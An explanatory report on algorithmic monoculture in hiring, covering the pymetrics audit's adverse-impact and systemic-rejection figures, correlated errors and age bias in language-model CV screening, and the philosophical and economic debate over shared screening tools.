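| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 for B |
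| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance (the significance test gives 6.3). When the two jobs are combined, the gaps cancel out exactly. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses the same pair of jobs to explain why they counted each position separately.

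The pooled pymetrics figures pass the four-fifths rule. The table shows Bommasani and colleagues' results for each position separately. They included a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the number of tests, which holds the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
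| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Among Black applicants, 31% applied to positions where Stanford HAI says the system discriminated against them. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications. "Discriminated" is also stronger than the paper's evidence supports, because the paper measures unequal pass rates and can't show whether another model would have served the employer as well with a smaller gap.

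Dividing the missing recommendations in the table's last row by the number of applications gives an average gap at these positions of about 29 percentage points between Black applicants and the group with the highest recommendation rate, and 25 points between Asian applicants and that group. Bringing Black applicants up to the highest rate at those 82 positions alone would have raised their pooled rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the White rate of 58.3%.

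Gaps in opposite directions, as in the invented example, seem to explain little of the masking, because White applicants faced adverse impact at only four positions. Dilution explains more of it, because about three-quarters of Black applications went to positions without a flagged gap, which pulled the average up. An auditor can therefore expect pooling to hide a serious problem at a minority of clients even when no client has a gap in the other direction. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool the data this way.

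Part of the count could still be luck, because the impact ratio compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and when groups are small, the best result is partly chance. But the same luck would lower the ratios of White applicants, who had 4 flagged positions against 82 for Black applicants. The effect of the missing data is harder to assess. Most applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect the true number of affected applications to be higher, though the share of positions with a gap could be higher or lower.

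Averaged across positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales, 0.81 in computing and mathematics, and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the last figure comes from only eight positions. Women faced adverse impact at 17 positions and men at one.

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* that the team doesn't know what causes the disparities. One possible cause is that a model can treat groups equally in pymetrics' own test data but not when a different mix of people applies for a particular job.

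### People whom no position accepted

About 84% of the people in the records applied to one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% (about 3,600 people) were not recommended for any. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) were not recommended for any.

Some systemic rejection would happen even if every position decided separately, in the same way that some people lose several coin tosses in a row. The independence baseline is the rate to expect in that case. For one person who applies to k positions, it is

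chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the selection rate of the first position, s₂ that of the second, and so on. Someone who applies to positions that pass 70%, 60% and 50% of applicants has a chance of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, of failing at all three. Averaging this over everyone with three applications gives the baseline for that number. If 9% of them actually get no recommendation, systemic rejection is three points higher than independent decisions would produce.

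In the pymetrics records, for every number of applications, the share of people with no recommendation was higher than independent rejections would produce, by far more than chance would explain. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that baseline from each position's actual rejection rate. As a rough approximation, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for all applications, 3.1% of people would have no recommendation after four applications and 0.02% after ten, which is less than one person among the 522.

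The design of the tool gives three reasons to expect it to reject the same people repeatedly. First, some positions used the same model, even at different companies. In all, 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model, though few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Second, different models may give similar weight to the same features, and 12 of the games were common to all positions. Third, pymetrics reused stored results, so one poor performance on the games could count against an applicant for most of a year, rather than only once as it would with separate tests.

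### The comparison with ordinary employers

Bommasani and colleagues ran the same calculation on the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applicants. Kline's team had not sent the same CV to many employers, so Bommasani's team had to decide which applications belonged to the same "person". They grouped applications with the same name, race, sex, age group, degree, club memberships and pronouns, and let other details, such as the address, differ.

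| Applications per "person" | Number of "persons" | Rejected everywhere | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The differences between the two columns of percentages are small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that their baseline realistically describes employers who don't share a screening procedure, and that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening.

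In the table, 29% of the invented applicants had heard from nobody after four applications, but only 10% of the real pymetrics applicants had no recommendation. This is because employers responded to only about a quarter of the invented applicants' applications, while the pymetrics models passed more than half of the real ones. The pymetrics applicants were therefore less likely to be rejected everywhere, though still more likely than the pass rates at their positions would suggest. A recommendation is also worth much less than a call from an employer, and many recommended applicants will have heard nothing further.

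### Other reasons for repeated rejection

The comparison has a weakness. Kline's team deliberately made its CVs equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about, so the data were almost bound to fit the independence baseline. Real applicants vary, and even employers who share no tool will tend to agree about the weakest and the strongest.

Ordinary agreement of this kind could produce numbers like those at pymetrics. Suppose 15% of applicants are weak at something that nearly every job needs. Each employer has its own test and decides alone, but rejects 88% of these people and 34% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is then 42%, as at pymetrics. After four applications, the share rejected everywhere is

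0.15 × 0.88⁴ + 0.85 × 0.34⁴ = 10%

and after ten applications it is 4%. Both match the observed figures, with no shared tool at all. It is easy to match three observed numbers with three invented ones, so this isn't evidence that pymetrics applicants really divide in this way. But it does mean that the excess over the baseline can't by itself separate a shared tool from a shared and accurate view of who is weak.

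Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality, so they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. There is some reason to doubt that quality explains all the shared rejections, since the positions ranged from manual work to finance and one would not expect the same people to be unsuitable for all of them. Reusing stored results also adds agreement unrelated to quality. Researchers could estimate how much by looking at people who came back after 330 days and played again. If their new results agreed with their old ones much less than the outcomes for two positions based on a single set of results, the reuse of chance results would be part of the cause. To find out whether rejected applicants would have done well, the employer would need the kind of trial Bana recommends in HR Dive, letting a random subset of applicants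 through the first stage and seeing how they fare.

Frequent applicants are also unusual. About one in 6,500 applicants applied ten times. Someone who gets a job usually stops applying, so those who continue are more likely to be people employers keep rejecting. That raises the rate of systemic rejection among frequent applicants even if the decisions are unrelated to one another.

Another problem is that the study counts positions rather than employers. Employers had 11 positions on average, and 555 models served all 1,746 positions. Some of the people with four rejections may therefore have applied for several jobs at one company, perhaps screened by the same model. Four such rejections would be the same decision repeated by a company that was entitled to make it, and the applicants could still apply to every other employer.

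Treating "not recommended" as a rejection matters more as the number of applications grows. If recruiters at each employer independently advanced just 5% of the applicants the model had not recommended, about 19% of those with four refusals would get through somewhere, and 40% of those with ten. For ten applications, the 4% would then fall to about 2.4%. In a pool of thousands, recruiters may advance fewer than 5%, so this correction is probably small for four applications but could be considerable for ten.

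### Simulated applications to hundreds of positions

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so the company could score people for jobs they had never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models. This produced usable results for 939 of them. All 939 got a recommendation from at least one model, and the person with the fewest had recommendations from 52 models (11%).

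Since nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers then kept, for each person, only the models that had scored at least one other applicant to a position that person had applied for. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They drew different numbers of models at random from each person's set and measured the share of people who got no recommendation. That share fell below 0.1% at 25 models, whereas it would have done so at 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

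The simulation is better evidence than the observed rates because it used a random sample of people, not only those who kept applying, and counted each model once, so two positions with the same model could not inflate the result. It can't remove the effect of quality, though, since a person who is weak at something most jobs need would also do badly in the simulation.

It also suggests that the burden falls on few people. An applicant recommended by 58% of the models, about the average pass rate, has virtually no chance of being rejected 25 times in a row. For an applicant recommended by 11%, the chance is about 6% if the models are drawn at random from all 495. Most applicants, then, were not shut out of the market by a single vendor with many different models. But a small group had to apply to many jobs just to reach a human reader, and they had no way of knowing they were in that group.

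This depends partly on how lenient the screens were. When the pass rate is above one half, even fairly similar models will disagree about most people at least once. If equally similar models had each passed only one applicant in ten, many more people would have been rejected by all of them.

### Earlier measurements and the choice of baseline

Researchers had compared systems with an independence baseline before the pymetrics study. According to *Monocultural Biases*, Bommasani, Creel and others found in 2022 that shared training components can make the outcomes of several kinds of machine-learning system more alike. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked at commercial systems for recognising emotions in faces, understanding spoken commands and judging the tone of a text. On each of eleven test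 datasets, three competing systems all failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of faces, the systems had error rates of 16%, 32% and 32%. If those errors were independent, all three systems would have been wrong on 1.6% of the pictures, but they were all wrong on 6.6%.

Improvements to one system did little for these cases. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of the gain came on items that both competitors also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. If hiring tools develop the same way, better tools will mostly benefit applicants whom other tools already accept.

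Toups and colleagues also had a human comparison, which the pymetrics study lacks. Two dermatologists and two models judged 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did. People's separate decisions can therefore be strongly correlated when some cases are harder than others. But the models' joint failures varied with skin colour. They were 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the doctors' agreement did not vary noticeably. This is a medical task with a known right answer, so it supports only the general lesson for hiring that how much decision-makers agree and whom their agreement affects are separate questions.

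Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of the baseline because what is difficult for one kind of judge may be easy for another, and a correction would favour one of them. They estimated that for difficulty alone to explain their results, about a quarter of the items would have to be two to five times as hard as the systems' overall error rates suggest. They regard this as extreme and conclude that difficulty is a partial explanation.

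Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on the baseline, the level of agreement the analyst treats as normal. They prove that with enough hidden factors in the baseline, any pattern of agreement can look like independence. They also trained 40 versions of one standard type of prediction model to guess whether people earned more than $50,000, and tested them against a baseline that allowed for how hard each case was. On their own, the 40 models seemed independent, because the baseline treated the cases they all got wrong as hard. Their similarity became visible when the researchers added other types of model that got some of those cases right.

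A baseline that allowed for differences between applicants would therefore reduce the excess in the pymetrics records, by an unknown amount. The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who needs work cares about how often applicants are rejected everywhere they apply. A regulator who wants to know how much a shared tool adds to that rate needs to compare it with separate tools or recruiters judging the same real people, and neither the pymetrics records nor Kline's invented CVs provide that comparison.

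### Language models from different companies

Employers who choose language models from different developers may still end up with tools that make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models on a public set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

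Jo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Kim's study, re-examined this result. When they allowed for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs. In the collection of mostly open models, they still found some real similarity, grouped by developer. In the other collection, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity. They did not retest the hiring part of Kim's study.

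Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of the combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models typically had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Sharing a developer made little difference to the correlation.

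The 0.65 correlation probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because the human ratings contain errors too. If a person rated a CV too generously, every model would seem too harsh on it. Even if the models' errors were unrelated to each other and as large as the human rater's, the method would still give a correlation of 0.5.

The hiring simulation doesn't depend on the human ratings. Each firm ranked the 60 applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). If they had all used one model, 75% would have had none. When each firm used one of the 20 models, drawn at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Using different models removed most of the systemic rejection that a single model would have caused, but left far more than random choice would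 have.

The researchers point out that some of the CVs may have been wrong for the job, so it is unclear how much of that 20% is a problem. All 20 firms also had the same job description, which real employers would not.

In a further simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms with one vacancy each. Thirty people had to go without a job however the firms screened, so a shared model could change who was hired but not how many. When all the firms used one model, the people hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Applying to many firms also helped less with a shared model. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times as likely if the firms chose at random. Whether such agreement is harmful is a separate dispute, and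 in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) some philosophers doubt that a shared algorithm even raises the risk of exclusion.

There is evidence that language models disagree more in practice than Kim's simulation suggests. *AutoScreen-FW* had three models judge the same CVs, and their final judgements differed for 39% of them. *Can AI Judge You?* found that the best cut-off between recommending and rejecting an applicant ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. Two employers using different models with the same pass mark of 65 could therefore reject different people, even if the models ranked the applicants in the same order. That disagreement would give some applicants a second chance, though for no good reason.

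### What later training adds

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. In *Monocultural Biases*, Matthew Bone, Fabian Stephany and Maria del Rio-Chanona compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different developer.

The researchers generated realistic vacancies and candidates for 76 graduate occupations from data on online adverts and career profiles. In each test, a model chose which of two candidates to interview for a vacancy. One candidate stayed the same, while the other had eight versions that differed only in name, to signal race and sex, and graduation year, to signal an age below 35 or above 45. Each model saw each version 20 times, ten times in each order of the two candidates.

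A candidate counted as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had chosen at random, independently of the others, about 1% of candidates would have been systemically rejected. The actual rate was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Most of the increase in agreement between models seems to come from better judgement of qualifications. How well a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices, while race, sex and age explained about 1.5% in both. When agreement between models is split into two parts, agreement about the candidates themselves, averaged over all eight versions, rose by 0.38 on the correlation scale, and agreement about how to treat the demographic groups rose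 by 0.09.

Ten competent judges comparing a strong candidate with a weak one should all reject the weak one, so a rise in systemic rejection is partly what an employer would hope for. The measure can't distinguish this justified agreement from a shared mistake. The eight versions had the same qualifications, however, so qualifications can't explain the differences between them.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
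|---|---|---|
| Systemic rejection, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest rate among the eight versions | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest rate among the eight versions | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Age accounted for most of the spread. With the post-trained models, 20.1% of older candidates were rejected by nearly every model, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Every post-trained model favoured the younger candidate, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training moved eight of the ten models further in that direction, and in the pooled estimate it made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose an older candidate.

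The shifts by race and sex were smaller and less consistent. Post-training moved the models 1.5 points towards Black candidates and 1.1 points towards women. Almost all of the shift by race came from two models that had favoured White candidates before post-training and roughly stopped doing so afterwards, which looks more like correction than the overcorrection some people suspect. About half of the shift by sex came from one model. Bias by age, unlike bias by race or sex, therefore looks shared by models from different developers, so an older applicant rejected by one model has less to gain from trying an employer that uses another.

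The developer of one model, Olmo, had published its intermediate stages, so the researchers could see where the change occurred. The penalty for age doubled, from about 5 to 10 points, when the model learned from examples of good answers, and hardly changed in the later stages. The same step also improved the model's use of qualifications the most. If this holds for other models, a developer can't remove the bias by skipping that step without also losing some of that improvement.

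The test described each candidate with only one job title, one degree and a list of skills, and the models had to answer with a name alone. A candidate who graduated 30 years ago and holds the same title as a recent graduate may therefore look like someone who has not advanced. A full CV would show the candidate's experience since graduating, which might reduce the penalty, or increase it if it made the candidate's age more obvious.

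The rate of systemic rejection also depends heavily on the question the models are asked. When Bone and colleagues had them rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the rates for the groups ranged from 0.4 to 0.9% with the base models and from 47 to 55% with the post-trained ones. The 17.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many people real employers would shut out. Under both questions, though, the models agreed more after post-training, and older candidates had higher rates of systemic rejection.

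## Whether shared screening is harmful: the arguments

In the pymetrics records, more people received no recommendation than would have if the decisions had been independent. Critics and defenders of algorithmic monoculture disagree about whether this wrongs those people or keeps them from getting jobs, partly because critics mostly count who gets past the screen, while defenders count who gets a job.

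### An error that every employer repeats

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman published the best-known argument against monoculture. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT wrote the fullest reply, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*.

Creel and Hellman first concede that an insurer does not wrong the claims clerk by rejecting the application because of the eight-month break, even if the break has no bearing on the work. The insurer has made a mistake and lost a good clerk. Creel and Hellman think employers must not discriminate by race or sex and should keep any promises about how they will choose, but don't owe applicants an efficient selection procedure.

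The next premise is that software repeats the mistake across companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that different CVs usually pass screening at different companies because the companies have different needs and their managers have different biases and preferences. If one tool replaces all those managers, it has the same blind spots everywhere. Tools from different vendors can also have similar blind spots if the vendors train them on similar data.

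Creel and Hellman then argue that shutting someone out of most of an important area of life, such as work, is a serious harm on almost any moral theory, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion doesn't provide one, and even a criterion that helps employers may not be enough when the exclusion is nearly complete. They therefore locate the wrong in the repeated exclusion rather than in the error. To reduce the repetition, they would stop one company's algorithm from dominating a sector and have employers choose at random among models that perform about equally well.

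Hedden and Raghavan retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* that fits this pattern. Kyle Behm applied for job after job without success, and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Creel and Hellman accept that the argument's reach depends on how complete the exclusion is. In the pymetrics simulation, no one failed every model, although a few people passed only a small share of them. That is a heavy burden for those few, but it does not shut them out of the market entirely.

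Creel has since developed the argument in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan describe. It rests on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. People whom a shared tool excludes everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion without simply moving it to somebody else. Creel would prefer each firm to randomise its screening. In her account, an applicant has had a chance at a job only if their score guaranteed that a person would consider them.

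### Many paths to a job

Another argument concerns the structure of opportunities more than the treatment of any one applicant. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, borrow the idea of a bottleneck from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society in which warriors get all the good things in life and a single contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were perfectly fair, a child with other talents would have no other way to get those things.

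A bottleneck is severe if it is both strict (it bars people outright) and pervasive (it affects many people and opportunities). One insurer's six-month gap rule is strict but not pervasive, while a score that most insurers buy from one vendor could be both. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can justify intervention even if the test is accurate and well motivated.

They argue that variety in tools, criteria or decision-makers is useful only if different people end up with opportunities, so they don't conclude that employers must use different tools. They imagine a society where a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% every year. Everyone there still has many chances. Conversely, ten employers with ten tools that all pick the same people offer no more paths than one employer would. This could happen, since language models from different developers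 often agree.

It is hard to decide when a bottleneck is too severe. A medical licensing exam is also strict and pervasive, but few people would want to loosen it. The argument is stronger against a general CV screen, which controls access to many kinds of work and measures competence much less directly.

### Leaving some places to chance

A single shared tool can also give more people a chance of being selected if it chooses partly at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend this using the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a claim is a fairness-based reason for someone to receive a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, each should have an equal chance of getting it. If their survival probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, Broome would find it implausible that the second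 patient should have no chance. He therefore favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when some people's claims are much stronger than others'. If one patient had a 0.99 probability of survival and another had 0.01, it would be wrong for the second to win. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the top candidates and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

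Suppose three employers each interview 24 of the same 100 applicants and use the same scores. If each employer takes the top 24, the same 24 people get three interviews each and the other 76 get none. If instead each employer takes the top 12 and fills the other 12 places by its own lottery among the next 24, each person in the lottery has about an even chance at each employer, so about 21 of the 24 get at least one interview. The number with no interview falls from 76 to about 67.

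In simulations with three or more employers, lotteries that lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2% cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. The loss of quality can be small because predictions near the cutoff are weak. In records of unemployed people in Switzerland, about 37% of those the models picked as most likely to stay out of work for at least a year did not. Drawing lots for half the places reduced the models' success by only 0.8%.

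They also tested a lottery for people who differ from most of the training data. It flagged about 20% of people as unusual and randomly redistributed among all of them the places that unusual people had already won. With one standard model, those were only 1.2% of the places. Since a quarter of all applicants got a place, each unusual person's chance was about 1.5%. The lottery changes which unusual people succeed but not how many. An employer that wanted more of them would need to reserve more places for the draw or use something like an exploration bonus.

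### When every employer adopts the better tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a tool can also leave employers with worse hires, even if the tool is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. The lists are identical if both firms use the algorithm, whereas recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes.

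A small example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to any employer. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The errors follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average worth of a firm's hire.

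| The firm uses | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.8, but would have gotten 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 50.0 on average. If both use recruiters, it gets its own recruiters' favourite among those left, worth 52.7, because its recruiters can spot a good candidate whom the first firm's recruiters missed. The first firm gains 2.2 points from the algorithm's greater accuracy, less than the 2.7 points the second firm loses.

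Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately, because the competitor then leaves better candidates available.

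The trap may arise only under narrow conditions, though. In the example, it exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm has reason to keep its recruiters, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The loss in the example is about half a percent, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. They also show that the conditions can fail, since with 15 candidates and a certain distribution of errors, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

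Later work supports a modest estimate of the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss when firms choose freely, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the result guarantees that firms get at least half of the best total they could have had. This guarantee is loose, but they add that the gap can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

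Firms also have some reason to avoid one another's tools. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an example in which half of all job seekers are highly productive and two firms use AI to screen them. The share of highly productive hires is 73% if one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, and 69% if both read the same documents. A firm that buys a popular tool to save money may still ignore the benefit of using a different one, or be unable to tell what its competitors use.

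### Many noisy judgments against one

With more employers, separate judgments can do much better. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which every firm would prefer the same applicants if it could see their true ability. Each firm sees only a score, equal to ability plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score for each applicant. Otherwise, each firm has its own score, with its own error. There are fewer jobs than applicants, every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

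When firms score applicants separately, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get a job, so only their best score matters. Suppose one applicant has an ability of 0.8 and another 0.6, and errors are equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With a single score each, the weaker applicant scores higher 32% of the time. With 25 scores each, both applicants' most favorable errors will be close to 0.5, and the weaker applicant's best score beats the stronger one's less than 1% of the time. As the number of firms grows, the people hired are almost exactly the ablest, although no firm judges well and none of them share information. A shared score doesn't improve this way, because adding firms adds no new assessments.

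This result depends on how the errors are distributed. In a later paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) proved that the opposite happens when very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution). The market then hires at random. Suppose that an error exceeds 10 one time in 10, 100 one time in 100, and so on. The largest of 25 errors would fall between about 18 and 87 half the time. A difference in ability of 0.2 is negligible next to such errors, so a person's best score mainly reflects luck.

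Neither paper settles the empirical question of which case is closer to hiring. Errors in scores on a fixed scale are limited. But a recruiter can greatly overrate a candidate because they went to the same school, and an applicant needs only one such recruiter.

A shared score can also benefit applicants. When every firm uses the same score, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. With separate scores, some successful applicants get offers only from firms they like less. Separate scores make able applicants almost certain of some job, while a shared score gives them a better chance of their favourite job but a real risk of none. A shared score also removes the advantage of people who can send many applications, since all of a person's applications get the same score.

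Peng and Garg assume that all firms value the same qualities, but they expect monoculture to do more harm if firms' needs differ, because a shared score gives less weight to strengths that only some firms value. That would matter most to atypical candidates, who may suit a few employers very well and most employers badly.

### The reply: the number of jobs

In both models, the same number of people end up without a job however the firms screen. This is the main point of Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the critics. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 result that shared screening can harm employers.

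Under monoculture, if each firm has one job to fill, another firm can still hire a person whom the first rejected. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up gets the next job. The usual worry, that all firms will reject a person whom one rejects, is therefore false in this case.

Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms, with Firm 1 hiring first. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank the three candidates in six ways, and C gets no job in the two that put C last.

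With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job in two kinds of case:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (three rankings), which gives another 6 pairs.

C therefore misses out in 12 of 36 cases, again one in three. With separate algorithms, C gets two evaluations instead of one, but so do A and B.

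The result follows from the set-up, which has two jobs for three people and favours none of them. One person is always left out, so sharing doesn't add to the number of people without work in this example. It can't show whether sharing leaves out the wrong people, because it gives no reason to choose one person over another.

### Groups, chances and repeated rejection

The same reasoning applies to groups, with some qualifications. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs, and ten of them belong to one group. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the chance that these ten people are the ones without jobs is about one in 17 trillion, whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90 separate ones. Separate algorithms are unlikely all to rank the group's members in the bottom ten, but members can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. For example, a person whom every firm ranks second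 gets no job if each firm's favourite is someone different.

Whether shared screening is harmful can depend on what is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

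Their test for harm to a group is whether every member goes without a job, however, which is extreme because real disputes are mostly about a lower share of jobs. Suppose half of all tools slightly favour men and half slightly favour women. If employers use many tools, the biases roughly cancel across the market, as they did among the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. If all employers use one tool, both sexes have the same expected loss before it is chosen, but whichever sex it disfavours is then at a disadvantage with every employer. Using many tools doesn't protect a group if they are all biased against it, as the ten post-trained models were against older candidates.

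Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm seems to give each person a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate algorithms give most people something in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the outcomes of separate algorithms are just as fixed once the order of hiring is settled, and that a shared algorithm can include randomness. They also doubt Broome's view that fairness requires a lottery even when one person's claim is stronger. Even if he is right, a system with no intermediate chances can be closer to the ideal than one that has them. For example, if two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

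This is a sound reply to the claim that intermediate chances are always better, but it isn't a good argument against a well-designed lottery, which would get closer to 90% and 10% than either.

The last version of the objection is that a shared tool may leave the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan show that separate tools can do so too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B is left out. A year later, the candidates have changed so much that both firms reverse their rankings. Firm 1 now hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B is left out again. If the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would move the person at the bottom to the top and get them a job.

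They expect any decent algorithm to account for things that change, such as new qualifications and recent performance at work. But a person without a job has no recent performance to show. The main thing that changes for them is the gap in their CV, which gets longer and makes the next rejection more likely.

They also consider the worry that a shared tool stops people from improving their prospects. They agree that applicants can't learn from a rejection if one firm passes its scores to the next, but call this a caricature of monoculture. Pymetrics came close to this by reusing stored results from its games, so someone who played badly in January could not do better in June, even with practice.

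### Pooled tools and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about information more seriously than the one about exclusion. They accept that separate judgments can pick better people than one shared judgment of the same quality, but they propose pooling the separate judgments in one shared algorithm.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose abilities followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same score. With separate tools, each firm had its own. With the pooled algorithm, every firm used the average of all the separate scores. The pooled algorithm chose the best candidates, because every decision used the information from all the scores. The separate tools did almost as well, and the ordinary shared tool did noticeably worse.

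Someone would first have to collect all those judgments, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. A vendor that sells one model to many employers isn't pooling their judgments, so the result supports a kind of monoculture that few employers could buy. Their other point, that separate tools make similar mistakes when they learn from similar data, applies more widely. It means real markets gain less from variety than models that assume independent errors predict.

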